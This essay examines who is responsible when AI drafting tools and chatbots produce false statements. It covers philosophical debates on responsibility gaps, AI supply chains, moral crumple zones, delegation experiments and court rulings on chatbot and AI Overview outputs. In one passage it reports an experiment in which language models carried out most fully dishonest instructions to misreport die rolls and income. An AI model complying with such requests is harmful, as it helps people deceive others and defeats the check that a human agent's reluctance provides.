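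Champagne argues in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that pressure on companies has to come before they release an autonomous machine, because afterwards they can point out that nothing they did caused the machine's particular decision. A declaration after the accident may help the walker, but one made before the consultancy adopts the tool also gives the consultancy a reason to check the drafts.

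### Accepting the gap

Königs does not rule out responsibility gaps, but he thinks that people who worry about them should explain when they occur and why they matter. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is clearly to blame. She would be even more clearly to blame if she knew that the risk was high or wanted to hurt someone. So a gap can arise only when everybody took reasonable care.

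This makes it hard to say what the machine's autonomy changes, because careful people are not usually to blame for accidents with ordinary machines either. If the false sentence in the footbridge report had come from a misprint in a reference book, we would not have blamed a careful engineer for relying on it. A defender of the gap could reply that a printer or editor would have been careless in that case, whereas an AI can make such a mistake without anyone having been careless. This difference is real, but it covers far fewer cases than Matthias's argument seemed to.

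Königs thinks we need not be very concerned even if there are some responsibility gaps. The most intuitive worry is that firms will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody is to blame for it. According to Champagne, Königs replies that an AI system's autonomy does not excuse carelessness, so careless firms still have something to fear. Gogoshin reports that Königs also defends legal sanctions on forward-looking grounds, which do not require anyone to deserve retribution.

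Champagne thinks this position is unstable because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that something is wrong, just as a calamity that bothered nobody would not be a calamity. Königs anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he says that if a gap must by definition be a problem, he would say there are no gaps. Champagne would regard this as progress, since outright denial is at least consistent.

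This part of the dispute is mostly about the word "gap". Königs could stop using it and still believe that nothing terrible follows when careful people cause harm and nobody is to blame.

Champagne's other, more substantial argument is that engineers cannot foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does. He compares such a machine to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that fly wherever they like. He asks whether we could justly hold a police officer responsible for where a bullet went if we gave the officer this revolver. But a drafting product is not much like the revolver, because a firm can check a draft before anyone relies on it. For autonomous robots, Champagne suggests keeping them off the market or demanding that the people who release them be answerable. The second suggestion is close to Himmelreich's view.

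### Tragic choices

Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict so that whatever we do, we leave something important undone. A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, may feel guilty afterwards even if she could not have done better.

Danaher thinks people cope with tragic choices by convincing themselves that the choices are not really tragic, by handing them to someone else, or by making them and living with the result. Handing a choice over often just moves the distress to another person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare the rest of us from viewing traumatic material by viewing it themselves. A machine presumably suffers no distress, so delegating to it causes less distress overall. But we lose this benefit if we then trace the machine's choice back to a human and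 make her bear the burden. Danaher therefore says we should accept the gap in these cases.

Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, denies that people lose any responsibility by delegating. Danaher illustrates this with hospital managers who let a machine divide a budget between treatments. On Di Nucci's view, if they would have been responsible for dividing it themselves, they are just as responsible when they use the machine. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is separate from the delegated choice and can be blameless even when that choice is painful, as when the parties to a dispute send it to an arbitrator. He also thinks that arguably no one should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place.

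That last reply weakens the case for using a machine. If the managers would deserve no blame for making the choice themselves, we could simply stop blaming them. Danaher answers that our habits of guilt and blame are hard to break, and that machines might help us break them. This may be true, but it is a claim about human psychology and needs evidence that people would blame the managers less.

His argument also applies to few AI outputs, because he limits it to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take account of the competing moral considerations. The load test involved no tragic choice, since it either took place or did not. The benefits letter was also a factual error, because it mentioned a job the woman never had. The argument has some force when the choice is tragic, as when a housing office has one flat and two equally desperate families.

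An organisation might pretend that a choice was tragic to avoid criticism. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's part in a decision behind a machine. Their example is Facebook, whose algorithms facilitated antisemitic advertising and which then appealed to the complexity of those algorithms. Danaher accepts that such pretence is a danger and wants organisations to show that a choice is tragic before they delegate it. If the machine then does serious and unexpected harm, he suggests compensating those harmed from a social insurance fund, without making any individual liable.

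### What we would lose without blame

Gogoshin questions whether blame is as valuable as the debate assumes. Philosophers have variously argued that blame deters wrongdoing, makes people more sensitive to moral reasons, lets victims protest and demand respect, and helps a community work out its norms when circumstances change. Some people also think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, which Gogoshin rejects. She argues that the practice of blaming people already has serious flaws, and that AI does not threaten the benefits that matter. She thinks we should be more concerned about how moral decisions get made, and about the people and agendas behind AI systems.

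In the careful engineer's case, losing the deterrent effect of blame would matter little, because there was no carelessness to deter. Losing its effect on norms seems more important. There is not yet much agreement about how thoroughly a firm should check an AI draft, and public anger about particular failures is one way people reach agreement. But for that, they need only discuss what went wrong and what the firm should have done, which they can do without finding a culprit, provided that the firm tells them what happened.

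### What is responsibility?

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the debate has made so little progress because the participants disagree about what responsibility is, usually without saying so. On one view, facts about a person, such as what she knew and controlled, make her responsible, and those facts determine whether our blame is right. The other view draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson and starts from our practices of reacting to people with resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes. On this view, being responsible means being someone towards whom these reactions are fitting.

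Oimann and Tollon examine seven authors. They place Sparrow, Himmelreich and Danaher among those who start from facts about the person, and Tigard among those who start from practices. They find nobody who starts from practices and also believes in a responsibility gap, perhaps because practices can adapt to new technology.

Those who start from our practices of holding others responsible insist that a reaction such as blame must be fitting, because small children would not become responsible if most people began to blame them. Psychological studies have found that people are willing to blame robots. Oimann and Tollon argue that someone like Tigard must therefore either take seriously the possibility that robots are responsible or explain why these reactions are mistaken.

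The diagnosis explains quite well why Tigard and Sparrow seem to talk past each other. It does not explain the disagreement between Himmelreich and Sparrow, who on this classification share a view of responsibility but disagree about whether control over a risk is enough. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) instead criticises the concept of a gap and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". But much of the disagreement about particular cases depends on facts that better concepts would not establish, such as what a consultancy can foresee about its drafting product or how many errors a careful check would catch.

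### The firm that relied on an AI tool in good faith

None of these philosophers discusses the careful consultancy, but their views have fairly clear implications for it.

| View | Is the careful firm to blame? | What should it do? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Himmelreich | Only if it took an unreasonable risk | Justify its decision to use the tool and its system of checks |
| Tigard | Probably not | Give its reasons, and perhaps apologise |
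| Kiener | Not unless an inquiry finds fault | Acknowledge its part and explain what it did; it can volunteer to answer first |
| Goetze | Not necessarily | Take responsibility, if its connection with the output is close enough |
| Königs | No | Possibly compensate the walker, as a moral duty separate from blame |
| Champagne | Hard to say, since the tool is not autonomous in his strict sense | Publicly accept the consequences before using the tool |
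| Gogoshin | This matters less than we tend to think | Make similar harm less likely |
| Danaher | His argument does not apply, because the choice was not tragic | Nothing follows from the argument |

Under most of the views that deny or fill the gap, the firm is not to blame but should still explain itself. To do that, it needs to know what the tool produced, who checked it and what they checked it against. A firm that keeps no such records may be unable to give the walker an explanation, which is the one thing it clearly owes her.

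## What one organisation can hand to another, and what it cannot

Suppose the consultancy has kept good records. It tells the walker that an engineer compared the draft with the inspection notes, but adds that another company's product wrote the false sentence, so she should complain to that company. Whether this reply is fair depends on what the consultancy handed over when it bought its subscription. A firm that outsources work might pass five things to another firm: the task, the duty to check the result, the duty to explain it, the cost of failure and the blame. These five work quite differently, although the phrase "outsourcing responsibility" makes them sound like a single act.

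### What an agreement can move

One organisation can easily hand a task to another. If the consultancy hires a testing firm to load the footbridge with sandbags and measure how far it sags, that job passes to the testing firm. The consultancy keeps some smaller jobs, such as choosing a competent firm and telling it which bridge to test. But when the consultancy subscribes to a drafting product, the vendor agrees to provide software that works roughly as described. It hasn't agreed to report on a bridge, and it probably doesn't know the bridge exists. The task of writing the report therefore stays with the consultancy, which is one reason its reply to the walker is poor.

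The duty to check is harder to hand over, because the consultancy owes it to somebody else. If you promise to feed a neighbour's cat, and your brother agrees to do it but forgets, the neighbour can still complain to you, because she never agreed to accept his promise in place of yours. The consultancy can likewise pay an outside engineer to check its reports. Its own staff then no longer need to read every line, but they must make sure that the engineer is competent and has the inspection notes. The consultancy still owes the council a properly checked report. The council could agree to release it from that duty, but this would not change what the consultancy owes the walker, because she has not agreed to any release. (The law has a stricter version of this idea, the non-delegable duty.) Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, report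 a similar rule in European data protection law, under which an organisation that controls the use of personal data keeps its obligations when it works through someone else's platform.

An agreement about checking usually adds a second checker without relieving the first firm. This may not make errors rarer, because each checker may relax in reliance on the other. Suppose one careful checker catches 90% of errors. Two working independently to that standard would miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If each relaxed and caught only 60%, together they would miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), more than the 10% that one careful checker would miss alone.

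It also matters whether the organisation that takes on a duty can perform it. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* describes employers who are legally answerable for hiring tools that they cannot inspect. New York City's law on such tools, which took effect in 2023, requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit but places no duties on vendors, who can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Researchers cited in the paper found that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports, though employers may have had reasons other than vendor secrecy for not posting. A contract that requires a client to verify all outputs has the same weakness as this law if the client cannot verify them. For example, a client can look up a citation but can't easily find out whether a ranking model has treated women unfairly.

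The consultancy and the vendor each have a duty to explain the part they know about. Only the consultancy can explain why it used AI for a safety report and why its engineer accepted the sentence, because those were its own decisions. It can hire a spokesman, but he can only repeat its reasons. The vendor can explain how the product turns notes into prose, and a contract can oblige it to keep logs and hand them over after an accident. This gives the walker a second source of explanation, but the consultancy must still explain its own decisions. A contract can also make explanation harder, for example if its confidentiality terms stop the consultancy from passing on what the vendor tells it.

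An organisation can pass on the cost of compensation more easily than it can pass on any duty. If the vendor or an insurer pays the walker's bills in full, she has little reason to mind that the consultancy didn't. But firms usually agree only to an indemnity, and the walker can still claim from whichever firm originally owed her the money. The consultancy therefore still has to pay her if the vendor goes bankrupt.

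A failure also calls for more than compensation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to a harm: halting it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. In the footbridge case, the council can close the bridge and the consultancy can withdraw its report, but only the vendor can change the product's built-in instructions, and only the developer can retrain the model. A firm that has agreed to pay for an error may therefore be unable to prevent it from happening again.

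One organisation cannot transfer blame to another by agreement, because a contract cannot change what each firm did and knew. Similarly, someone who volunteers to take responsibility after an accident cannot change what the people involved did and knew.

Outsourcing can still affect who deserves blame, because it changes what each firm does. Suppose the consultancy chooses a good testing firm, briefs it properly and has no reason to doubt its results, and the testing firm then makes up a figure. The testing firm is to blame and the consultancy probably isn't, but not because the contract transferred the blame. The contract left the consultancy with a smaller job, which it did well, and the testing firm did the larger job badly. If the consultancy had picked the cheapest firm it could find and asked no questions, both would be to blame, and neither would be less to blame because the other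 was too.

### Many hands

When dozens of people each contributed a little, it can be hard to say how much moral blame any of them deserves. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, which discusses decisions in modern governments. Two common solutions are to hold the person at the top responsible or to hold the whole group responsible. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility and prefers to ask what each official caused and willed. In the footbridge case, the first solution would blame a managing director who had never heard of the bridge, and the second would blame the receptionist. Thompson's approach is fairer to both of them, but finding out what each person did takes far more work.

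Thompson later argued, in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), that the problem also makes failures harder to investigate and correct. If nobody can establish how the invented load test got into the report, the next report may well contain another.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. As Cobbe and colleagues explain, she pointed out that computer systems are usually the work of groups and organisations, often with components that others have developed. She counted many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, along with the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the practice of owning software while refusing liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four for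 machine learning. The belief about bugs has a modern equivalent, because people who regard hallucination as inevitable may stop asking who decided to accept it.

"Many hands" covers at least two different situations. The philosophers Braham and van Hees call it a responsibility void when several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible, and fragmented responsibility when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Outsourcing often fragments responsibility. The vendor might be responsible for the missing warning beside the invented sentence, the consultancy for the fact that nobody asked for the test records, and the council for leaving the bridge open without reading past the summary. Each can truthfully deny responsibility for the whole accident, and the walker may feel passed from one office to another, but this is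 not a void, because she has a separate complaint against each of the three.

The AI responsibility gap may be just another case of the problem of many hands, which is much older than AI. Llorca Albareda's *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap reduces either to many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible. According to an earlier summary by Llorca Albareda (2024), the gap appears because nobody has the control that responsibility requires, and how we should understand it depends on what kind of agent the AI system is. If the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it through the idea of a responsible collective. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or is not a moral agent at all, the gap is a case of many hands. On this account, AI still makes a difference because people have new things to be responsible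 for, such as databases and training criteria, and because there are so many systems in so many places.

The argument fits the footbridge well, but it doesn't seem to cover every case. A hobbyist might write a learning program alone, train it on her own data and run it in her own garden, where it does something she could not have foreseen. Only one person is involved, yet Matthias's argument would apply to her as much as to a lift manufacturer. The remedies also differ, because a complete record of who did what would do much to solve a problem of many hands but would not help if everyone in the record had acted reasonably. Llorca Albareda is probably right about most of the cases a firm will meet, since commercial AI nearly always involves many hands.

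*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes a way to rank the parties by responsibility. In Hilbert's view, every AI output reflects human choices at five layers: the goal the model learns to pursue, its training, its deployment in a product, the user's prompt, and supervision afterwards. Each party's responsibility depends on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the result was. This gives a sensible order for the footbridge case, where the intentions were increasingly specific. The developer intended to build a model that produces text, the vendor intended to help professionals write reports, and the consultancy intended to produce this report on this bridge. The ranking does not determine what share each party owes, which Hilbert lists as one of four gaps that still need reform.

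### Can the company itself be to blame?

Thompson responds to the problem of many hands by looking for responsible individuals. Another reply is that the company is responsible as an agent in its own right. The best-known defence of this idea comes from the philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List, in Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) and their joint book *Group Agency* (2011). Part of their argument is that a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports.

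Suppose the consultancy recommends keeping a bridge open only if the timber is sound, the load test is valid and the inspection is recent. Three partners vote on each point.

| | Timber sound? | Load test valid? | Inspection recent? | Keep the bridge open? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partner B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Partner C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The firm, by majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

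Every partner thinks the bridge should close, but the firm's procedure of voting point by point leads it to recommend keeping the bridge open. The procedure is not obviously foolish, because it lets the firm give consistent reasons for its decisions, and this makes it harder to blame the partners for adopting it. Pettit thinks that if we hold only individuals responsible in such cases, some of the responsibility will be left unassigned. On his view, a company is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and has enough control to act on its judgement. A consultancy with procedures for reviewing evidence and revising its conclusions can meet all three conditions.

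Pettit and List don't think that blaming a company has to let individuals hide behind it, because a company and its members can be responsible at the same time, just as two firms can. The thirty-report manager is no less to blame if the consultancy is also to blame. A more basic worry is that a company has no feelings and cannot regret anything. It can still acknowledge a wrong, change its procedures and make amends, which may be most of what the walker wants from it. She may find the apology more convincing if the people making it also mean it.

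List extended the comparison to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which treats both companies and AI systems as non-human agents that pursue goals. He tentatively concludes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has arranged to take over the liability. Only the second option is of much use to a firm at present, and arranging who will pay does not determine who deserves blame.

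The idea of group agency fits several companies much less well than it fits one. Suppose the developer knows that its model tends to report planned events as if they had already happened. The vendor knows that engineers use its product for safety reports. The consultancy knows that these particular notes mention a load test planned for later in the week. Anyone who knew all three facts could have predicted the false sentence, but nobody knew all three. If three departments of one company had held these facts, we could fairly say that the company should have put them together, because it has managers whose job is to make departments share information. The three companies have no shared board, no common procedure for weighing evidence, and no way to decide anything as a group, so it would be odd to blame the supply chain as a whole. Cobbe and colleagues note that firms in a supply chain may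 not even know of each other, let alone have decided to work towards the same outcome.

The remaining question, for each company separately, is whether it should have told the others what it knew or asked them what they knew. The developer can be to blame for keeping quiet about a known weakness even though it had never heard of the bridge.

### How far each firm can see

How much a firm could have learned by asking depends on its position in the supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which a firm cannot see its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but often nothing beyond that. In the footbridge case, the chain is short enough for the consultancy to know which developer is behind its drafting product, but it may not know who labelled the developer's training data or which cloud company runs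 the model.

The horizon makes risks hard to assess, because an assessment needs information about both training and use, and often no firm in the chain has both. It also affects records, because a firm that doesn't know who may later ask it for an explanation doesn't know what to keep, and may not know whom to ask for the rest.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways to see further along the chain, such as tracking how data flows between firms or running "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out. They accept that such checks reveal only one or two steps of the chain. Like the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, they think large providers can push accountability onto their customers. They think providers can do this because a customer usually depends far more on its provider than the provider depends on any one customer.

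This is a good reason not to expect a small consultancy to audit a developer, but a firm can learn a lot about a tool without seeing inside it. The consultancy could run the inspection notes from 200 old jobs through the product and compare the drafts with the reports it issued. If the product invented a test in one draft out of 50, the chance that 200 drafts would contain no invented test is about 2% (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). The comparison would miss very rare errors, and the firm would have to repeat it when the vendor changed the model, which vendors do regularly. Still, a firm that has never made such a comparison cannot attribute everything it didn't know to the horizon.

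### "I didn't make the gun"

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that preventing it was a job for someone else in the supply chain.

The reasons varied with their position in the chain. One participant near the start compared himself to someone who makes machinery for making pipes. He said he could hardly stop a customer from turning a pipe into a gun barrel, "because I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle, who assembled translation demonstrations from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the framework he used, because others had built it. He also did not think it was his job to deal with bias in the output, and placed final responsibility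 with the client who would deploy the service. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to the users, but he was relieved that programme managers kept him away from customers.

Widder and Nafus connect this with modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one part without understanding the others. This is a sensible way to write code, but they argue that engineers come to treat their obligations to other people the same way, as someone else's part of the work.

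The pattern had exceptions, and people in the chain could evidently see past their own module when they had a reason to look. One engineer's team was asked to track the movements of garment workers, and she saw from the videos that they worked from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Another participant said that his company had cancelled a contract after press reports of unethical use, because of the effect on the company's reputation.

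The sample was small and came partly from personal contacts and referrals, so we can't infer from it how common these attitudes are. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, and people who build general-purpose chatbots today may find it harder to think of users as somebody else's concern. The engineers' statements are evidence of their beliefs about where responsibility lies, and those beliefs could be wrong. But the beliefs matter in practice. If the developer expects the vendor to deal with invented facts, the vendor expects the consultancy to do it, and the consultancy assumes that the vendor already has, all three relax because they rely on someone else, as the pair of checkers did.

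### The moral crumple zone

When everyone in the chain expects someone further along to take responsibility, the blame may end up with the last human in it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator, who takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent.

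One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and water drained out. The operators thought the system had too much water in it and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Newspapers reported that the main cause was human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed.

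Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator's cooling tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Blaming only the operators leaves out the managers and the people who designed the control room.

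The junior engineer with thirty reports is in a similar position. Her firm's manual requires a qualified person to review every draft, so when a false sentence gets through, the obvious conclusion is that she failed. A firm can create a crumple zone like this unintentionally by adding a human check without giving the reviewer enough time. Investigators should ask what the reviewer could see and how long she had, as well as what she missed.

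A whole firm can also become a crumple zone if it has to answer for defects that its suppliers hid from it. The employers who cannot inspect their hiring tools can fairly claim to be in this position. The consultancy's claim is weaker because it chose to use the product and could have tested it on past projects, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island did not choose their control room.

### Experiments on delegation and blame

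Delegating a task can change how people behave as well as who gets the blame. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls. They paid one cent for each point reported, so people could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, instructing it by writing explicit rules, choosing a set of examples for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

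About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% with explicit rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and the results were very similar among those who did. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people finding it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell it out.

Next, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They did not ask the machines to cheat significantly more than they asked the humans. In a later experiment about declaring income for tax, people wanted machines to declare 83% of their income on average, and humans 85%. The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though they earned more by obeying. Language models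 carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

Those last figures come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so they are weak evidence about current models. The result about vague instructions should stay relevant for longer, because it concerns people, and the first two experiments involved no language model. It is less clear that it holds for firms. The participants were individuals playing for cents, with no colleagues, clients or reputation to consider. They were also deciding whether to lie, whereas most false sentences in work documents are honest mistakes. In a company, someone might object to a dishonest instruction, but more people can also share the discomfort of following it. The nearest commercial equivalent of the dial is perhaps a manager who tells staff to use AI to halve the time spent on reports and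 doesn't mention checking.

Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012) studied how people react to someone who delegates a decision. One player could share money equally among four people, choose an unequal split that favoured himself and a partner, or let the partner decide. The players who lost out could then punish the others. When the partner chose the unequal split, they mostly punished the partner and largely spared the player who had delegated. But the partner was a person who knew exactly what was at stake, and a vendor that doesn't know how its system's output will be used is a less natural target.

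People also seem to judge a company less harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, does something wrong. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) report eight studies about companies whose hiring discriminated against women. Participants were less outraged if an algorithm had made the decisions than if a human had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. It is therefore unclear how far the effect extends to an invented load test, where nobody would suspect either a person or an algorithm of prejudice. The participants were also reading about strangers, and a client who has paid for a bad report may be less forgiving.

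An outside firm can have a similar effect. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), Paharia, Kassam and colleagues described a drug company that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. Some participants read that the company raised the price to $9, and others that it sold the rights to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. The first group judged the company more harshly, although patients paid less in their version. But people who read both versions side by side thought selling the rights was worse. The experiment concerned a deliberate price rise rather than an error, and the participants had no money at stake. It suggests that outsourcing protects a firm from blame most when nobody asks what would have happened if the firm had done the work itself. A client disputing a bad report has good reason to ask that.

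## How courts decide whose statement or act an AI output is

A court must first decide whose statement or act an AI output is, a step lawyers call attribution. People may blame a company less when an algorithm or an outside firm caused the harm, but courts have rarely accepted a company's claim that an output was not its own. Companies that relied instead on their warnings, or on the care they took, have sometimes won.

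### The airline and its chatbot

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives. According to its chatbot, passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

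Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and he called it remarkable. Press reports often present his description as the airline's own argument. The member replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

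This made the false answer Air Canada's own statement, but Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. That meant showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was on a linked page of its site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fare paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

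The weakest part of the decision is the finding that Air Canada was careless. Air Canada provided no evidence of how it had tested its chatbot, or even of what kind of chatbot it was, so the tribunal in effect inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the chatbot and the page. An airline that could show thorough testing might win the case even if the tribunal attributed the chatbot's statements to it. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not produce them, so the decision doesn't show whether a well-drafted disclaimer would work.

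Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for academic lawyers, called the Moffatt ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step beyond earlier cases, which concerned tools that somebody had programmed in advance. It may not have been a step at all, because Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot could easily have been programmed in advance too.

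The principle doesn't depend on the technology, though, and seems likely to spread. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* suggests that organisations in England may be liable if they present AI outputs as communications on their behalf or encourage users to rely on them. That fits the idea that a company can commit itself to what its chatbot tells customers even if it did not foresee the exact words.

### False statements about outsiders

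Moffatt was a customer who believed the chatbot. When an AI system makes a false statement about someone, that person may never have used the system, and what matters is how other people read the statement.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a state trial court in Georgia decided such a case. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation and had given it a link. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. It then produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the organisation's money. The real lawsuit did not mention Walters. Riehl soon found that the summary was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

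The court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, on several independent grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had displayed a message that it couldn't read the document, OpenAI warned users that outputs could be wrong, and Riehl had not believed the summary. The court also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI fell below the standard of a reasonable developer. The company's knowledge that its model sometimes produced made-up information was not enough to show this. Walters could not recover damages either, because he had suffered no actual loss.

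None of these grounds required the court to decide whether the words were OpenAI's. The argument about warnings also depends a good deal on Riehl being sceptical and able to check the output. If a man's neighbours had read in ChatGPT's output that he was a convicted child abuser, believed it and driven him out, OpenAI could hardly have argued that nobody took the statement seriously, though it could still have argued that it was not careless.

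On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court granted a publishing house and its subsidiary an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results (LG München I, 2026). When users typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview that followed began with "Yes", described dubious business practices and subscription traps, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. It mixed up the publishers with other companies, and the first source it listed was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers.

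German courts have traditionally treated search engines as intermediaries. Under a 2018 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, a search engine operator has to act against other people's content only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that people could find little on the internet without search engines, and that an operator cannot investigate every page its search engine lists.

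The Munich court thought AI Overviews were different. The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings and, above all, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms. The court also reasoned that people can use the internet well without AI summaries, and that Google could at least have compared the text with the pages it was supposed to summarise. Google did not do so even after the publishers had complained by letter, email and online form.

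The court was also worried that the publishers might have no remedy if Google was not responsible for the false claims, since the linked websites had not made them. It treated this legal version of a responsibility gap as a reason to attribute the statement to Google. Legal rules about attribution exist partly to decide who should have to correct a mistake, so they are less vulnerable to the objection a philosopher could raise, that wanting somebody to be responsible does not make them so.

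The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's response that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. That defence is weaker because the claims about the publishers had not appeared on the web.

The Munich court found that the overview itself contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so we can't conclude from the two cases that warnings to users protect a company in Georgia but not in Munich. Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that people who make a self-contained statement are normally liable for it even if readers could find out that it is false, as newspapers are for front-page headlines. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link. A prominent warning beside the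 text might have made some difference, though this second point suggests that the court would not have given it much weight.

The cases also differ in ways that have nothing to do with warnings.

| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | Munich ruling on Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the claimant wanted | Damages | An order to stop repeating the claims |
| Did fault matter? | Yes | No |
| Who saw the output | One journalist, who checked it | Potentially anyone searching for the shop |
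| Complaint before the lawsuit | No request for a retraction | Several notices to Google |
| Result | Judgment for OpenAI | Injunction on most points, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach |

The most important difference is probably the remedy. Under German law, a court can order a person who causes an unlawful interference with someone's rights to stop, even if that person was not careless, so OpenAI's precautions would not have defeated a claim like the publishers'. But the injunction does not require Google to pay the publishers for lost business.

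Such an order may still be hard to obey. Google said that an update had already removed the disputed texts, but the court held that similar ones could reappear. In a separate case, LG Berlin II (2026) noted that Google's AI tools generate a new text for every query, so nobody can be sure of getting the same answer twice. Unlike a newspaper, which can delete a false sentence, a company whose model writes each answer afresh can only make a false claim less likely or block the subject altogether.

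Some of the disputed sentences in the Munich case counted as opinions, which German law protects strongly. The court gave them less protection because they came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction. Google therefore had to answer for the overview as its own statement without the full freedom of a speaker. This is consistent if, as some philosophers think, asserting something means committing oneself to it, whether or not one believes it. On that view, Google committed itself to the answer by offering it to the public.

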